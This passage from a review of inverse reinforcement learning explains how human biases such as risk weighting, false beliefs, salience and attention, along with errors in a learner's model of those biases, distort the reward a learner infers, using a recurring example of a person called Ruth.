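Each learner did better with the kind of person it assumed. The simpler learner kept choosing worse actions when the simulated people followed prospect theory, even as it received more comparisons. When the people averaged correctly, the other learner's extra parameters were unnecessary and slowed it down. The researchers scored the learners by how well their actions compared with the simulated person's, so a learner could score well by reproducing her attitude to risk without separating it correctly from her reward. They present the results as preliminary and have not tested the method on real people.

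Most methods infer one number for the reward of an action, even if the reward varies. Two actions with the same average reward then look alike, although a cautious person might avoid the more variable one. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) infers a whole distribution of rewards, but not how cautious the person is. The researchers choose the risk measure in advance, and in most experiments they use the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. If the person cares less about bad outcomes than this implies, the method could attribute the difference to the rewards.

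### False beliefs about what an action will do

Knowing how a person weighs risks doesn't help if she is wrong about what will happen. Suppose Ruth thinks her oven runs cool, so she turns it up and burns dinner. A learner that assumes she understands her oven will infer that she likes burnt food. Evans and colleagues' learner could allow for a false belief about a fact, such as whether the noodle shop was open, whereas Ruth is wrong about what her actions will do.

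In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer mistakes of this kind by first observing people pursue known goals. When Ruth follows a recipe, for example, the intended dish is known, so an algorithm can infer what she believes about the oven from how she uses it. It can then use that belief to infer what she wants when she cooks without a recipe.

Their model of the person is noisily rational, but it calculates her Q-values from the consequences she expects:

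Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the person assigns to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the value she expects from then on. Ordinary IRL sets T to the true probabilities and looks for the reward function R. Reddy and colleagues begin with tasks where R is known and look for the T that makes the person's actions most probable.

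The learner can't work out what a person believes her actions will do from one task alone. If she is trying to reach a café, the learner can explain any route by concluding that she thinks every turning leads there. The researchers therefore use several tasks with different goals and assume that her beliefs are the same in all of them. They can also limit the possible beliefs by assuming that she expects each action to have an effect that one of the available actions really has.

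To test whether this improves the inferred reward, they simulated a person on a grid of 49 squares who was confused about which way each key moved her. The standard learner, which assumed she understood the keys, inferred the wrong rewards. The new method learned her beliefs from known tasks and then inferred accurate rewards. Learning her beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

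The researchers also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The learner was given the players' intended landing site, and calculated that their actions would have made more sense if the game had been running more slowly.

The software used this inference to help players. When a player fired a thruster, it calculated where she expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

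It is less certain that the players had false beliefs. Someone who knew exactly how fast the game was but reacted too slowly might play much the same way. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may understand the true physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The software could help in any of these cases, so its success doesn't show which explanation is correct. The researchers also didn't infer an unknown reward from the human players, so the evidence that the method improves reward inference comes only from the simulation.

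The method also depends on a person's beliefs staying the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Reddy and colleagues' work and similar studies assume a person's policy never changes, but someone who keeps crashing will probably adjust. Beliefs inferred while a person pursues one goal may not apply to the next if she is an optimist, because an optimist's beliefs vary with what she wants.

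### Odds learned from experience

In Kwon and colleagues' tower task, most people chose the stable tower, although prospect theory with its usual parameters predicts that they would choose the unstable one. When the probability-weighting parameter g is 0.61, the unstable tower's 20% chance of success gets a weight of 26%. With the curved value function also applied, the unstable tower has a perceived value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The model fitted people's choices because the researchers estimated new parameters for them.

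One possible reason is that participants weren't told the odds of a collapse. People in the survey watched five videos of each tower, and the unstable one succeeded in one of its five. Those in the laboratory practised ten times. *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making* (Haines, Kvam and Turner, 2023) reviews evidence that people tend to overweight rare events when they are told the odds, but underweight them when they learn the odds from experience.

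When people choose between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, their choice tends to depend on how they learn the odds. Those who read the odds tend to take the $3, as though they overweight the 20% chance of getting nothing. Those who learn the odds by repeatedly sampling the options tend to choose the gamble.

People underweight rare events partly because they take few samples. Someone who samples the gamble five times has a 33% chance of seeing it pay every time, in which case she may reasonably think that it always pays. People also give more weight to recent results, which are less likely to include a rare event. But an experiment still found underweighting when it made the proportions people saw match the true probabilities, and a meta-analysis of more than 6,000 participants reached a similar conclusion.

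Two studies that fitted prospect theory to people's choices found the reverse gap, with rare events carrying more weight when people learned the odds from experience than from a description. One of them found the usual gap when one option was certain and the reverse when both were risky.

Haines and colleagues argue that the usual way of fitting prospect theory to these choices is itself misleading, because it assumes that people remember every sample perfectly. They propose that a person updates her estimate p of an outcome's probability after each sample:

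new p = p + A × (I − p)

I is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and A is her learning rate. Suppose A is 0.5 and her first estimate is the value of I for her first sample. If she sees $4 three times and then $0, she estimates a 50% chance of winning. If she sees $0 first and then $4 three times, she estimates 87.5%. The usual analysis assumes 75% in both cases and attributes the difference in her choices to how she weighs probabilities.

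One study compared models of this kind using choices from 104 people, who each faced 114 gambles in both forms. Models of learning and memory explained choices that differences in probability weighting and outcome value did not. Some apparent probability weighting may therefore be a false belief the person formed while learning.

This matters for IRL because it often learns from people acting on odds they know from experience. Drivers, for example, rarely see a stated probability that the car in front will brake. Applying the 1992 curve to such behaviour could make a learner's inferences worse. Suppose Ruth has bought tickets for her local raffle for years, and now treats a 5% chance of winning as 2%. If the prize is worth 100 to her, a ticket is worth 2. A learner that assumes she uses the true probability will infer that the prize is worth 40. A learner that uses the curve to correct for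 overweighting will assume she treats the chance as 13%, and infer that the prize is worth only 15.

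## How do vividness and attention change the inferred reward?

Suppose Ruth's neighbour wins the weekend by the sea and shows her the photographs. Ruth knows that her own chance in the next raffle is still 5%, but she now buys more tickets. The weekend is worth 100 to her, so a ticket is worth 5. If the photographs double the weight she gives the weekend, she values a ticket at 10. A learner that assumes she weighs the odds correctly will infer that the weekend is worth 200 to her.

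Vividness is how strongly an outcome comes to mind or draws attention, apart from its size, delay and probability. Researchers can test for it by holding those three fixed, changing something else, such as what a person has just seen, and checking whether the person's choices change. They also ask people which outcome comes to mind first. A large gain or loss is often easier to remember than a small one, and its size then affects choices through both its value and the attention it gets.

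### Outcomes that stand out

*Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2021) identifies three things that draw attention to an outcome: contrast with its surroundings, surprise, and prominence, which means being easy to see or recall. A first-time visitor to an airport may be so struck by the price of water that she goes thirsty. Someone may buy a convertible on a sunny day without thinking about driving it in the snow. A learner that assumed balanced attention would infer that the traveller wasn't very thirsty and that the driver didn't mind the cold.

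The same three economists had already given a mathematical account of contrast. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, consider a person choosing between two gambles. If one pays x and the other pays y in some situation, they suggest measuring how much that situation stands out by

|x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

where θ is a positive constant. A bigger difference stands out more, but any given difference stands out less when both payoffs are large. The person ranks the possible situations from most to least salient and multiplies the probability of the one ranked k by δᵏ. She then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If δ is 1, she uses the true probabilities, and the lower it is, the more she concentrates on what stands out.

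This can explain an inconsistency called the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But if both options lose a 66% chance of $2,400, most people prefer the resulting 33% chance of $2,500 to the 34% chance of $2,400.

A learner that assumes correct weighting and no random error can't explain both choices. The first choice implies that going from $2,400 to $2,500 is worth less than 1/33 as much as the first $2,400, while the second implies that it is worth more.

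In salience theory, the possibility of getting nothing when $2,400 was certain stands out in the first choice. If δ is 0.7, the person gives this 1% chance a weight of 1.8%, which is just enough to make her take the certain payment, although the gamble is worth $9 more on average. In the second choice, both options will probably pay nothing, and the possibility of winning $2,500 when the other gamble would have paid nothing stands out. With the same δ, she therefore chooses the gamble with the larger prize.

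In prospect theory, the weight given to an outcome depends on its probability. In salience theory, people overweight a rare outcome if it stands out and underweight it otherwise. Bordalo and colleagues report experiments in which they could make the Allais paradox appear or disappear by describing the payoffs differently. A learner would therefore need to know what the person was comparing and how the options looked to her, and a record of her choices may not include either.

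### Imagining a few outcomes

People can also give an outcome too much weight because they imagine it too often. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu) models a person who judges an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. One method is to imagine each outcome as often as it would really happen and average them. This gives the right answer on average, but it works badly when a disaster is rare.

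Suppose riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −1 billion, and every other outcome is worth between −1 and 1. The average loss is about 1,000, so the ride is a bad idea. But someone who imagined outcomes as often as they really occur would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster.

Statisticians deal with this problem by importance sampling, which means drawing important outcomes more often than they occur and then giving each a smaller weight to compensate. Lieder and colleagues propose that people do something similar:

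chance of imagining an outcome ∝ p × |u|

Here p is the outcome's probability and u is how much better or worse it is than the alternative. The person then weights each imagined outcome by 1/|u| and takes the weighted average. With this method, the first outcome she imagines is the motorcycle disaster more than 99.8% of the time.

The argument for this method depends on the estimate's bias, which is how far it is from the truth on average, and its variance, which is how much it changes from one attempt to the next. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. As the person imagines more outcomes, the squared bias shrinks much faster than the variance, so it makes sense to choose the method with the least variance, even if it is biased. Strictly, that method weights each outcome by its distance from the action's average value. The person is still trying to estimate that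 average, so she uses a rough guess such as zero in its place.

With only a few imagined outcomes, the 1/|u| weights don't fully correct the bias. Someone who imagined a single outcome of a game of Russian roulette would almost certainly imagine dying. She would then judge the game as though death were certain, making it seem six times as bad as it is on average. But she would make the right decision after imagining one outcome, whereas she would need to imagine 51 to be equally reliable if she imagined outcomes at their true rate.

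### A frightening outcome that hardly ever happens

Suppose Ruth gets 1 more unit of value from eating a fried dinner than a baked one. Frying has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire, which would lose her 2,000 units. This risk lowers the expected value of frying by 0.2 units, so frying is still better by 0.8.

Then she sees a news report about a kitchen fire, and for the next few months she gives the risk ten times its proper weight. She now treats the risk as a loss of 2, which makes baking seem better by 1. With a β of 1, she fries on 27% of evenings. A learner given the true odds and how much she likes fried food infers that a fire would be a loss of 20,000 to her. Software acting on this estimate would accept a loss of 1.5 per meal to remove the risk, although the risk is a loss to her of only 0.2. It would also rank a fire as worse for her than a car crash that would be a loss of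 5,000.

Thinking about fires too often doesn't always lead the learner to infer an exaggerated penalty. Under the sampling rule, about one in six of the evenings Ruth imagines would include a fire. Lieder and colleagues show that, for a choice between two options, their method reduces to counting how many imagined outcomes favour each one. If Ruth imagined three evenings and went with the majority, she would fry 93% of the time, and the learner would have no reason to exaggerate the penalty.

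If someone asked Ruth what she would pay to avoid frying and she imagined just one evening before answering, one time in six she would think of a fire and exaggerate by naming the full 2,000. In a simulation of people valuing insurance, Lieder and colleagues found that the model overestimated the expected loss about 80% of the time, and that its estimate was at least twice the true value in 64% of cases. A learner would therefore need to know how Ruth uses the outcomes she imagines, as well as how often she imagines them.

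Years of frying without an accident could instead make Ruth take the risk too lightly, because people tend to underweight rare events when they learn the odds from experience. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found in an experiment that this effect was considerably larger than the extra weight people gave to extreme outcomes. People still underweighted a rare outcome when it was extreme, though by less.

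### How well the sampling model fits people

Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate how common it was (rank correlation 0.46). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 but underestimated moving house by about half. But the extreme events were also rarer, and people may overestimate rare events whether or not they are extreme.

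Experiments by Christopher Madan and colleagues avoid this problem. Participants repeatedly chose between doors on a screen and learned the payoffs from experience. One door always gave 20 points, and a risky door gave 40 or nothing with equal probability. Two other doors worked the same way, but with losses. Afterwards, people tended to remember the 40-point outcomes first and to think they had been more common than the zeros. They chose the risky door on 45% of gain trials and 35% of loss trials. With its parameters fitted to the data, the sampling model gave 54% and 36%.

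Every uncertain outcome in this experiment had a probability of 50%, so a curve that depends only on probability can't overweight one outcome and underweight the other. A learner that didn't model memory would have to infer that people like risk more when they can gain than when they can lose.

*Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* reports two more experiments with the same pattern, and extreme outcomes were again usually the first to come to mind. The cause is less certain. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* explains a similar pattern without relying on memory, using the gap between the reward people expect and the one they get, but its simulations show that overweighting extreme experiences could also produce the pattern.

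Lieder and colleagues also tested their model on 60 choices between gambles with stated odds. Its mean squared error in predicting how often people took the riskier option was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for a standard version of prospect theory and about 0.012 for the best models. But the number of imagined outcomes that fitted best ranged from 1 to 10 across the data sets, so a learner couldn't safely estimate this number in one setting and use it in another.

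The sampling model doesn't replace probability weighting either. It doesn't predict reversals like the one between $100 and a chance of $130, which depend partly on the probabilities. It also does little to explain the effect of a takeaway's smell, which attracts Ruth's attention without changing how good the food is. In their 2021 review, Bordalo and colleagues say it is not yet known whether efficient sampling can account for contrast, surprise and prominence together.

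### Inferring what a driver overlooks

All these tests used payoffs that the researchers already knew. The evidence on inferring an unknown reward is much thinner for vividness than for discounting or risk. For discounting, Skalse and Abate proved what behaviour can and can't reveal. For risk, Singh and colleagues estimated costs and attitudes to risk together from ten people's driving. The two closest studies on attention concern which objects or goals a person attends to, rather than how vividly she imagines an outcome. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) used only simulated drivers, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested 12 people after telling them what to aim for.

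In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a driver notices some of the objects on the road and plans as though the others weren't there. She chooses a set of objects, C, at the start of the trip and keeps to it, with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢnᵢ(C))

V(C) is the average reward she would actually get by planning with only those objects in mind. |C| is the number of objects, and each one adds one unit of effort. The last term is her bias, where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the set and λᵢ is her tendency to notice that type. Someone from a warm place might tend to overlook ice, and so have a negative λ for it.

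If λ is −10 for ice, the driver is likely to notice a patch only if noticing it would improve her reward by more than 11. She will almost always miss a patch if noticing it would improve her reward by 5, and almost always notice it if the improvement would be 20. In one of the researchers' examples, a simulated driver with this bias drove over one patch of ice and avoided another. With λ at −100, the driver drove over both and risked sliding into parked cars.

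The learner infers λ from the driver's route. For each possible set of objects, it calculates how likely the route would be if the driver had noticed only those objects, then averages over the sets. In a test on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world, with 125 trips each, the learner estimated the biases for ice and traffic cones well but was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried a penalty of 100 and ended the trip, so drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias.

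Standard IRL assumes that the driver sees everything, so it can explain driving over ice only as a mistake or a liking for ice. To compare the two methods, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 trips by a driver that tended to overlook ice. They gave the standard learner the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. The learner could also adjust the driver's β, discount factor and rate of random choices.

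Even the best fit was poor. The real driver used two icy patches between the cones about equally often, whereas the fitted driver used mainly the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers chose this road to show that the fit can be this poor, so the result doesn't show how often that happens. A separate bonus for each patch might have fitted better, but it would have been a poor guide to the driver's behaviour on another road.

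They then used a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each simulated driver noticed only one other vehicle at a time, and three biases about the vehicles' relative motion affected which one it noticed. In one motorway scene, a driver that saw only the car ahead drove almost as well as one that saw everything, but a driver that saw only a car behind crashed. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different biases and recorded 80 trips, about 12 minutes of driving, for each. They report that the learner reliably recovered the biases but needed at least this much data to do so.

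The learner had two big advantages: it was given the drivers' rewards, and the drivers chose what to notice exactly as it assumed. The study therefore shows that a learner can infer attention when it is given the reward, which is the reverse of the usual IRL problem. Real drivers also notice new things during a trip, which the model doesn't allow for.

### Asking about what someone left out

Merker and colleagues do try to infer the reward. In their example, someone teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and doesn't think about a nearby laptop, so the robot sometimes passes close to it. The robot can't tell from her demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

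Their model gives every feature of the task its own β:

P(route) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is how much of feature i the route contains, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. Suppose her θ is 2 for both the cup and the laptop, but her β is 1 for the cup and 0.1 for the laptop. A learner that assumes β is 1 for both will infer a θ of 2 for the cup and 0.2 for the laptop. If she ignores the laptop completely, its β is zero and any θ for the laptop fits her behaviour equally well.

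The method first uses a language model to exclude features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to a fork. It then looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. To judge how much variation is a lot, it simulates people who do and don't attend to each feature. The robot then says which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high β for that feature and a low β for the rest. It assumes the opposite for the original demonstrations.

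The researchers first tested this in simulation with four features: the angle of the cup, its height above the table, and its distances to the laptop and to a person. Each simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more in response to the robot's questions. Asking about the features that varied most generally recovered the reward better than asking about random ones, and nearly as well as when the robot knew what the teacher had ignored. The improvement was smaller for some pairs of features, and there was little to gain when the teacher had ignored height, because those demonstrations often kept the cup low anyway.

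Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot try the task, and after the robot named the neglected feature. The inferred reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). These differences are small, since 1 on this scale is the difference between the worst available route and the best.

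Most of the improvement came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it weighted them all equally, naming the feature made the reward worse by 0.017, about the same as the other conditions. When the researchers applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But those weights were justified only if the robot had told people what to concentrate on. People responded to the request, since they mostly reported emphasising the feature it named and were less consistent about the others. They found the task no less work, and only five of the 12 preferred this way of teaching.

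The experiment didn't test whether the robot could discover something a participant had really overlooked. The researchers supplied the original demonstrations, told participants to care about all four features, and made sure the robot always named the right feature. They also knew the correct reward in advance.

Drawing attention to a feature can also create a new distortion. Bordalo and colleagues point out that a salesman can persuade a customer to buy overpriced insurance by truthfully telling her that her phone might break. Similarly, after hearing a robot ask about the laptop, a person may keep the cup much farther from it than she would normally want. The robot would then treat her exaggerated caution as its most reliable evidence of how much she cares about the laptop.

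## How wrong does the reward become if the distortion is ignored?

A learner that ignores a distortion can get a reward badly wrong, as it did with Ruth's lunch, her weekend by the sea and the kitchen fire. It can try to avoid such errors by modelling the distortion, but nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward.

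Three analyses seem to disagree about how wrong the reward becomes. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan find that ignoring a bias can be worse than learning nothing from the behaviour, but that a rough model of the bias often helps. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, a smaller error in the model of the human guarantees a smaller error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead the learner to infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

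### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because checking an inferred reward requires knowing the true one. To find out what real people want, they would first have had to assume something about those people's biases.

They started from the equation for the value of a state to someone who chooses perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

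For each action, the Bellman equation averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state over all possible outcomes, then selects the action with the highest average. The researchers created each bias by changing one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Choose by the noisily rational formula | Random error |
| Probabilities | Raise them to a power n and rescale; if n is 2, an 80% chance becomes 94% | Overestimating one's control over events |
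| Probabilities | Inflate or shrink each one according to how good the outcome is | Optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Take logarithms and multiply losses by a constant | Loss aversion |
| Adding present and future rewards | Keep mainly the larger of the two | Attending only to the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Lower γ, stop after h steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

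The list leaves out prospect theory's weighting curve, although a power n below 1 also overweights rare outcomes. The only case that covers vividness is the person who attends to the most intense moment.

The researchers generated 20 small random worlds. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action could lead to either of two next states. Three of the states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched a person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that saw nothing would give each candidate a probability of 1/64 and have a log loss of 4.2.

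When the learner wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, its log loss rose sharply, sometimes above the loss from keeping to the prior. This can happen with Ruth's dinners. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that cooking is better by 2 or that the takeaway is better by 2, and starts with even odds, which gives a log loss of 0.7. Cooking is in fact better, but Ruth undervalues tomorrow's lunch and buys 20 takeaways in 25 evenings. If the learner assumes she is noisily rational with a β of 1, it then gives the truth odds of about one in ten trillion, a log loss of 30.

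Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the default learner in these simulations always assumed a β of 10. With a β of 0.1, the learner watching Ruth would have a log loss of only 3, which is still worse than the prior but suggests that some of the damage in the random worlds came from the learner's overconfidence. Ghosal and colleagues' results also suggest this, since estimating β reduced the harm from some biases.

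A learner that assumed the right type of bias could often do much better than the default of assuming random error, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. It could also do better if it got the type slightly wrong. When a simulated person planned a fixed number of steps ahead, a learner that assumed steep discounting did better than one that assumed random error. When the person discounted steeply, a learner that assumed a fixed number of planning steps also did better.

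Correcting in the right direction can still make the estimate worse if the correction is too large. Tomorrow's lunch is worth 5 to Ruth, but she counts it at half its value, so a learner that ignores the distortion infers 2.5. A learner that assumes a weight of 0.9 infers 2.8, and one that assumes 0.7 infers 3.6. But one that assumes 0.3 infers 8.3, which is further from the true value than 2.5 is.

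### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

Contrary to their expectations, Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about her reward than a perfect chooser does, provided that the learner knows the bias exactly and watches for long enough. This happened for at least one strength of every type of bias except loss aversion, and optimism helped most. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the biases made the reward harder to infer.

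If someone always chooses perfectly, their choices may not show how much they want something. If Ruth never erred, she would cook every evening whether cooking was better by 0.1 or by 10. With a β of 1, she cooks on 52% of evenings in the first case and almost every evening in the second. Chan and colleagues prove this using a choice between one action with a positive reward θ and another with a reward of 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, so a learner can tell only that θ is positive. A noisily rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. A learner that knew β and this exact probability could therefore work out θ. In practice, it would have to estimate the probability from a limited number of choices, and large values of θ would be hard to tell apart.

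Short-sightedness can also make people with different rewards behave differently when they would behave the same if they planned further ahead. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane that held two slower cars. The candidate rewards differed only in how much the driver cared about keeping up her speed, with a weight of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough.

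The table shows how well two methods then inferred the reward. The first is Bayesian, and its log loss would be 1.386 if it learned nothing. The second searches for the single set of weights that fits best. Similarity is 1 if those weights have the same proportions as the true ones. Return measures how well a car drives with the inferred weights, from 0 for continuing straight at constant speed to 1 for the best possible driving.

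| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four candidates, the expected log loss is about 0.69 if the behaviour splits them into two pairs, and 0.824 if it separates one from the other three. The driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about which candidate was correct.

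This result depends on favourable conditions. The learner was given the driver's exact planning horizon, and the second method started its search from the true weights. The returns also vary less than the similarities, so a car could drive fairly well with weights that were quite wrong.

A bias can also hide other parts of the reward, as Ruth's short planning depth hid how much she would enjoy sharing a stew with her friends. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might one day be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. That would make sense only if the robot was unsure about the preferences that short-sightedness reveals.

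### How a tiny error in the model can ruin the reward

The simulated biases were mostly large. Hong and colleagues ask what happens when the model is almost right. They measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between each action's actual probability and its probability under the model, then averages these logarithms, weighted by how often the person takes each action. The divergence is 0 if the model is exactly right, and 0.43 if Ruth cooks on half of evenings and the model predicts 88%.

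Their first theorem shows that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to a very wrong reward. It applies to tasks where an action can be any number in a range, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any such task, any model and any finite set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, for every reward she might have. Yet her observed actions lead the learner to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

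In an example adapted from the paper, Ruth likes her flat cool and can turn a heating dial to any point between 0 and 1. She behaves as the model predicts, except that she is a billion times more likely than predicted to choose a setting within a trillionth of the top. She still does this less than once in a thousand evenings, so the divergence is only about 0.01. But a learner whose only observation is one of these evenings will infer that she likes her flat hot.

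The theorem requires each observed action to be the most likely one for that person, but the data can still be unlucky. The top of the dial is Ruth's most likely exact setting, even though she nearly always chooses something else. Observing more evenings would soon correct the learner's mistake about this Ruth. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice, since the person's quirk has to coincide with the actions the learner happened to see.

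### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Their second theorem gives a limit on the error. If the behavioural model meets a condition called strong log-concavity, then on average

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

Roughly, the condition is that the fit between the model and the behaviour has a single peak as the reward varies, and falls away from it in every direction. The number c is the fit's minimum curvature. The larger c is, the more clearly the behaviour identifies one reward.

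With plenty of data, the learner infers the reward that fits the behaviour best. If the true reward is a distance D from the inferred one, it fits worse by at least cD²/2. But the true reward fits worse than the best conceivable model by at most the divergence, and the inferred reward can't fit better than that model. So cD²/2 is at most the divergence, and D² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

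Suppose the learner is estimating only how much better cooking is than the takeaway, and this gap is known to lie between −2 and 2. With β at 1, c is about 0.105. Ruth cooks on half of the evenings because she undervalues the lunch, so the learner infers a gap of 0 when the true gap is 2. The squared error is 4, and the theorem limits it to 8.3. If the learner allowed for gaps between −5 and 5, the limit would rise to about 130. People with very large gaps nearly always make the same choice, so the fit hardly changes from one large gap to the next and c becomes small.

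If the learner also has to infer how much of the value comes from dinner and how much from the lunch, the theorem gives no limit, because many combinations fit Ruth's choices equally well and c is therefore zero. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a single reward fits best.

The condition can fail even with one unknown number, θ. In their counterexample, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. This would happen if going up led to a choice between rewards of θ and 10 − θ, while the other direction led to a reward of 6. Someone who keeps going up might then have a θ of 2 or 8, so the fit has two peaks.

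For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself. If the person's discount factor is γ₁ and the learner assumes γ₂, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

They prove a similar limit for people who are wrong about what their actions will do. Both limits shrink to zero as the mistake does, but they can be very loose. If Ruth discounts at 0.5 a day and the learner assumes 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 160, while the actual divergence is 0.43. The formulas are therefore little help in judging how accurate a particular inference will be.

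### From simulated pilots to human ones

In the experiments, the error in the inferred reward was more closely related to the divergence than the formulas guarantee. In one set, a simulated person on a small grid could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1. She moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer only the value of the goal, within a range of 1 to 4. As the researchers made the person more short-sighted, or more confident that she would go where she intended, the error in the inferred value rose gradually with the divergence, and no small divergence produced a huge error.

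The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander where the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly their thrusters would push them sideways, and others were only partly trained.

Ten people then played the game, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate them all. Like the players in Reddy and colleagues' study, these people had trouble with gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. The researchers tested behavioural models that mixed that policy with a near-perfect pilot. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the imitation policy's share of the mix grew.

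This is evidence that a real human bias need not behave like the adversarial example. But each model in the series was a blend of the wrong model and the right one, so every step led directly towards the truth. Researchers improving a model of human behaviour don't know what the right model is, and may fix one error while leaving another that the first had partly cancelled. The learner was also estimating only a single number, so the ambiguity between dinner and lunch didn't arise.

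### What makes two rewards close

Hong and colleagues measure the error in an inferred reward by its Euclidean distance from the true one. Skalse and Abate object that this distance is a poor guide to whether acting on the inferred reward would be safe. Ruth's rewards are 1 for cooking, 3.5 for the takeaway and 5 for the lunch. If a learner infers 10, 35 and 50, the distance is about 56, but every ranking is correct. If it infers the correct rewards for both dinners but 2.7 for the lunch, the distance is only 2.3, but the takeaway now seems better than cooking.

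They use the STARC distance instead, which compares how two rewards rank policies. To remove differences that never affect the ranking, it treats each reward as a vector and replaces it with the shortest one that differs from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. It then rescales this vector to a length of 1. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two rescaled rewards. It is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so you can infer almost nothing about one ranking from the other.

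For example, a learner that ignored Ruth's tiredness on weekday evenings inferred that cooking was better than the takeaway by 1 and that a walk was better than a film by 2. The true gaps were 2 and 1. For these two separate choices, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0.32, even though the learner picks the better option each time.

A small STARC distance also limits how much a person can lose. If software switches to a policy that is at least as good under the inferred reward, the loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. If the distance is large, some such switch would cause a large loss.

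Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model ε-robust to a given kind of mistake if every reward the model could infer from the behaviour is within ε of the true one. The model must also be able to explain the behaviour, and must be accurate to within ε when there is no mistake. The assumption of perfect choice fails this last condition when ε is small, because people with quite different rewards can have the same best policy.

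For the noisily rational model, a mistake is tolerable exactly when the person behaves like a noisily rational person whose reward differs from hers by at most ε. A wrong β is tolerable because it only rescales the reward. Some distortions could be tolerable too. If Ruth valued tomorrow's lunch at 4 instead of 4.5, she would act like a noisily rational person who liked leftovers a little less.

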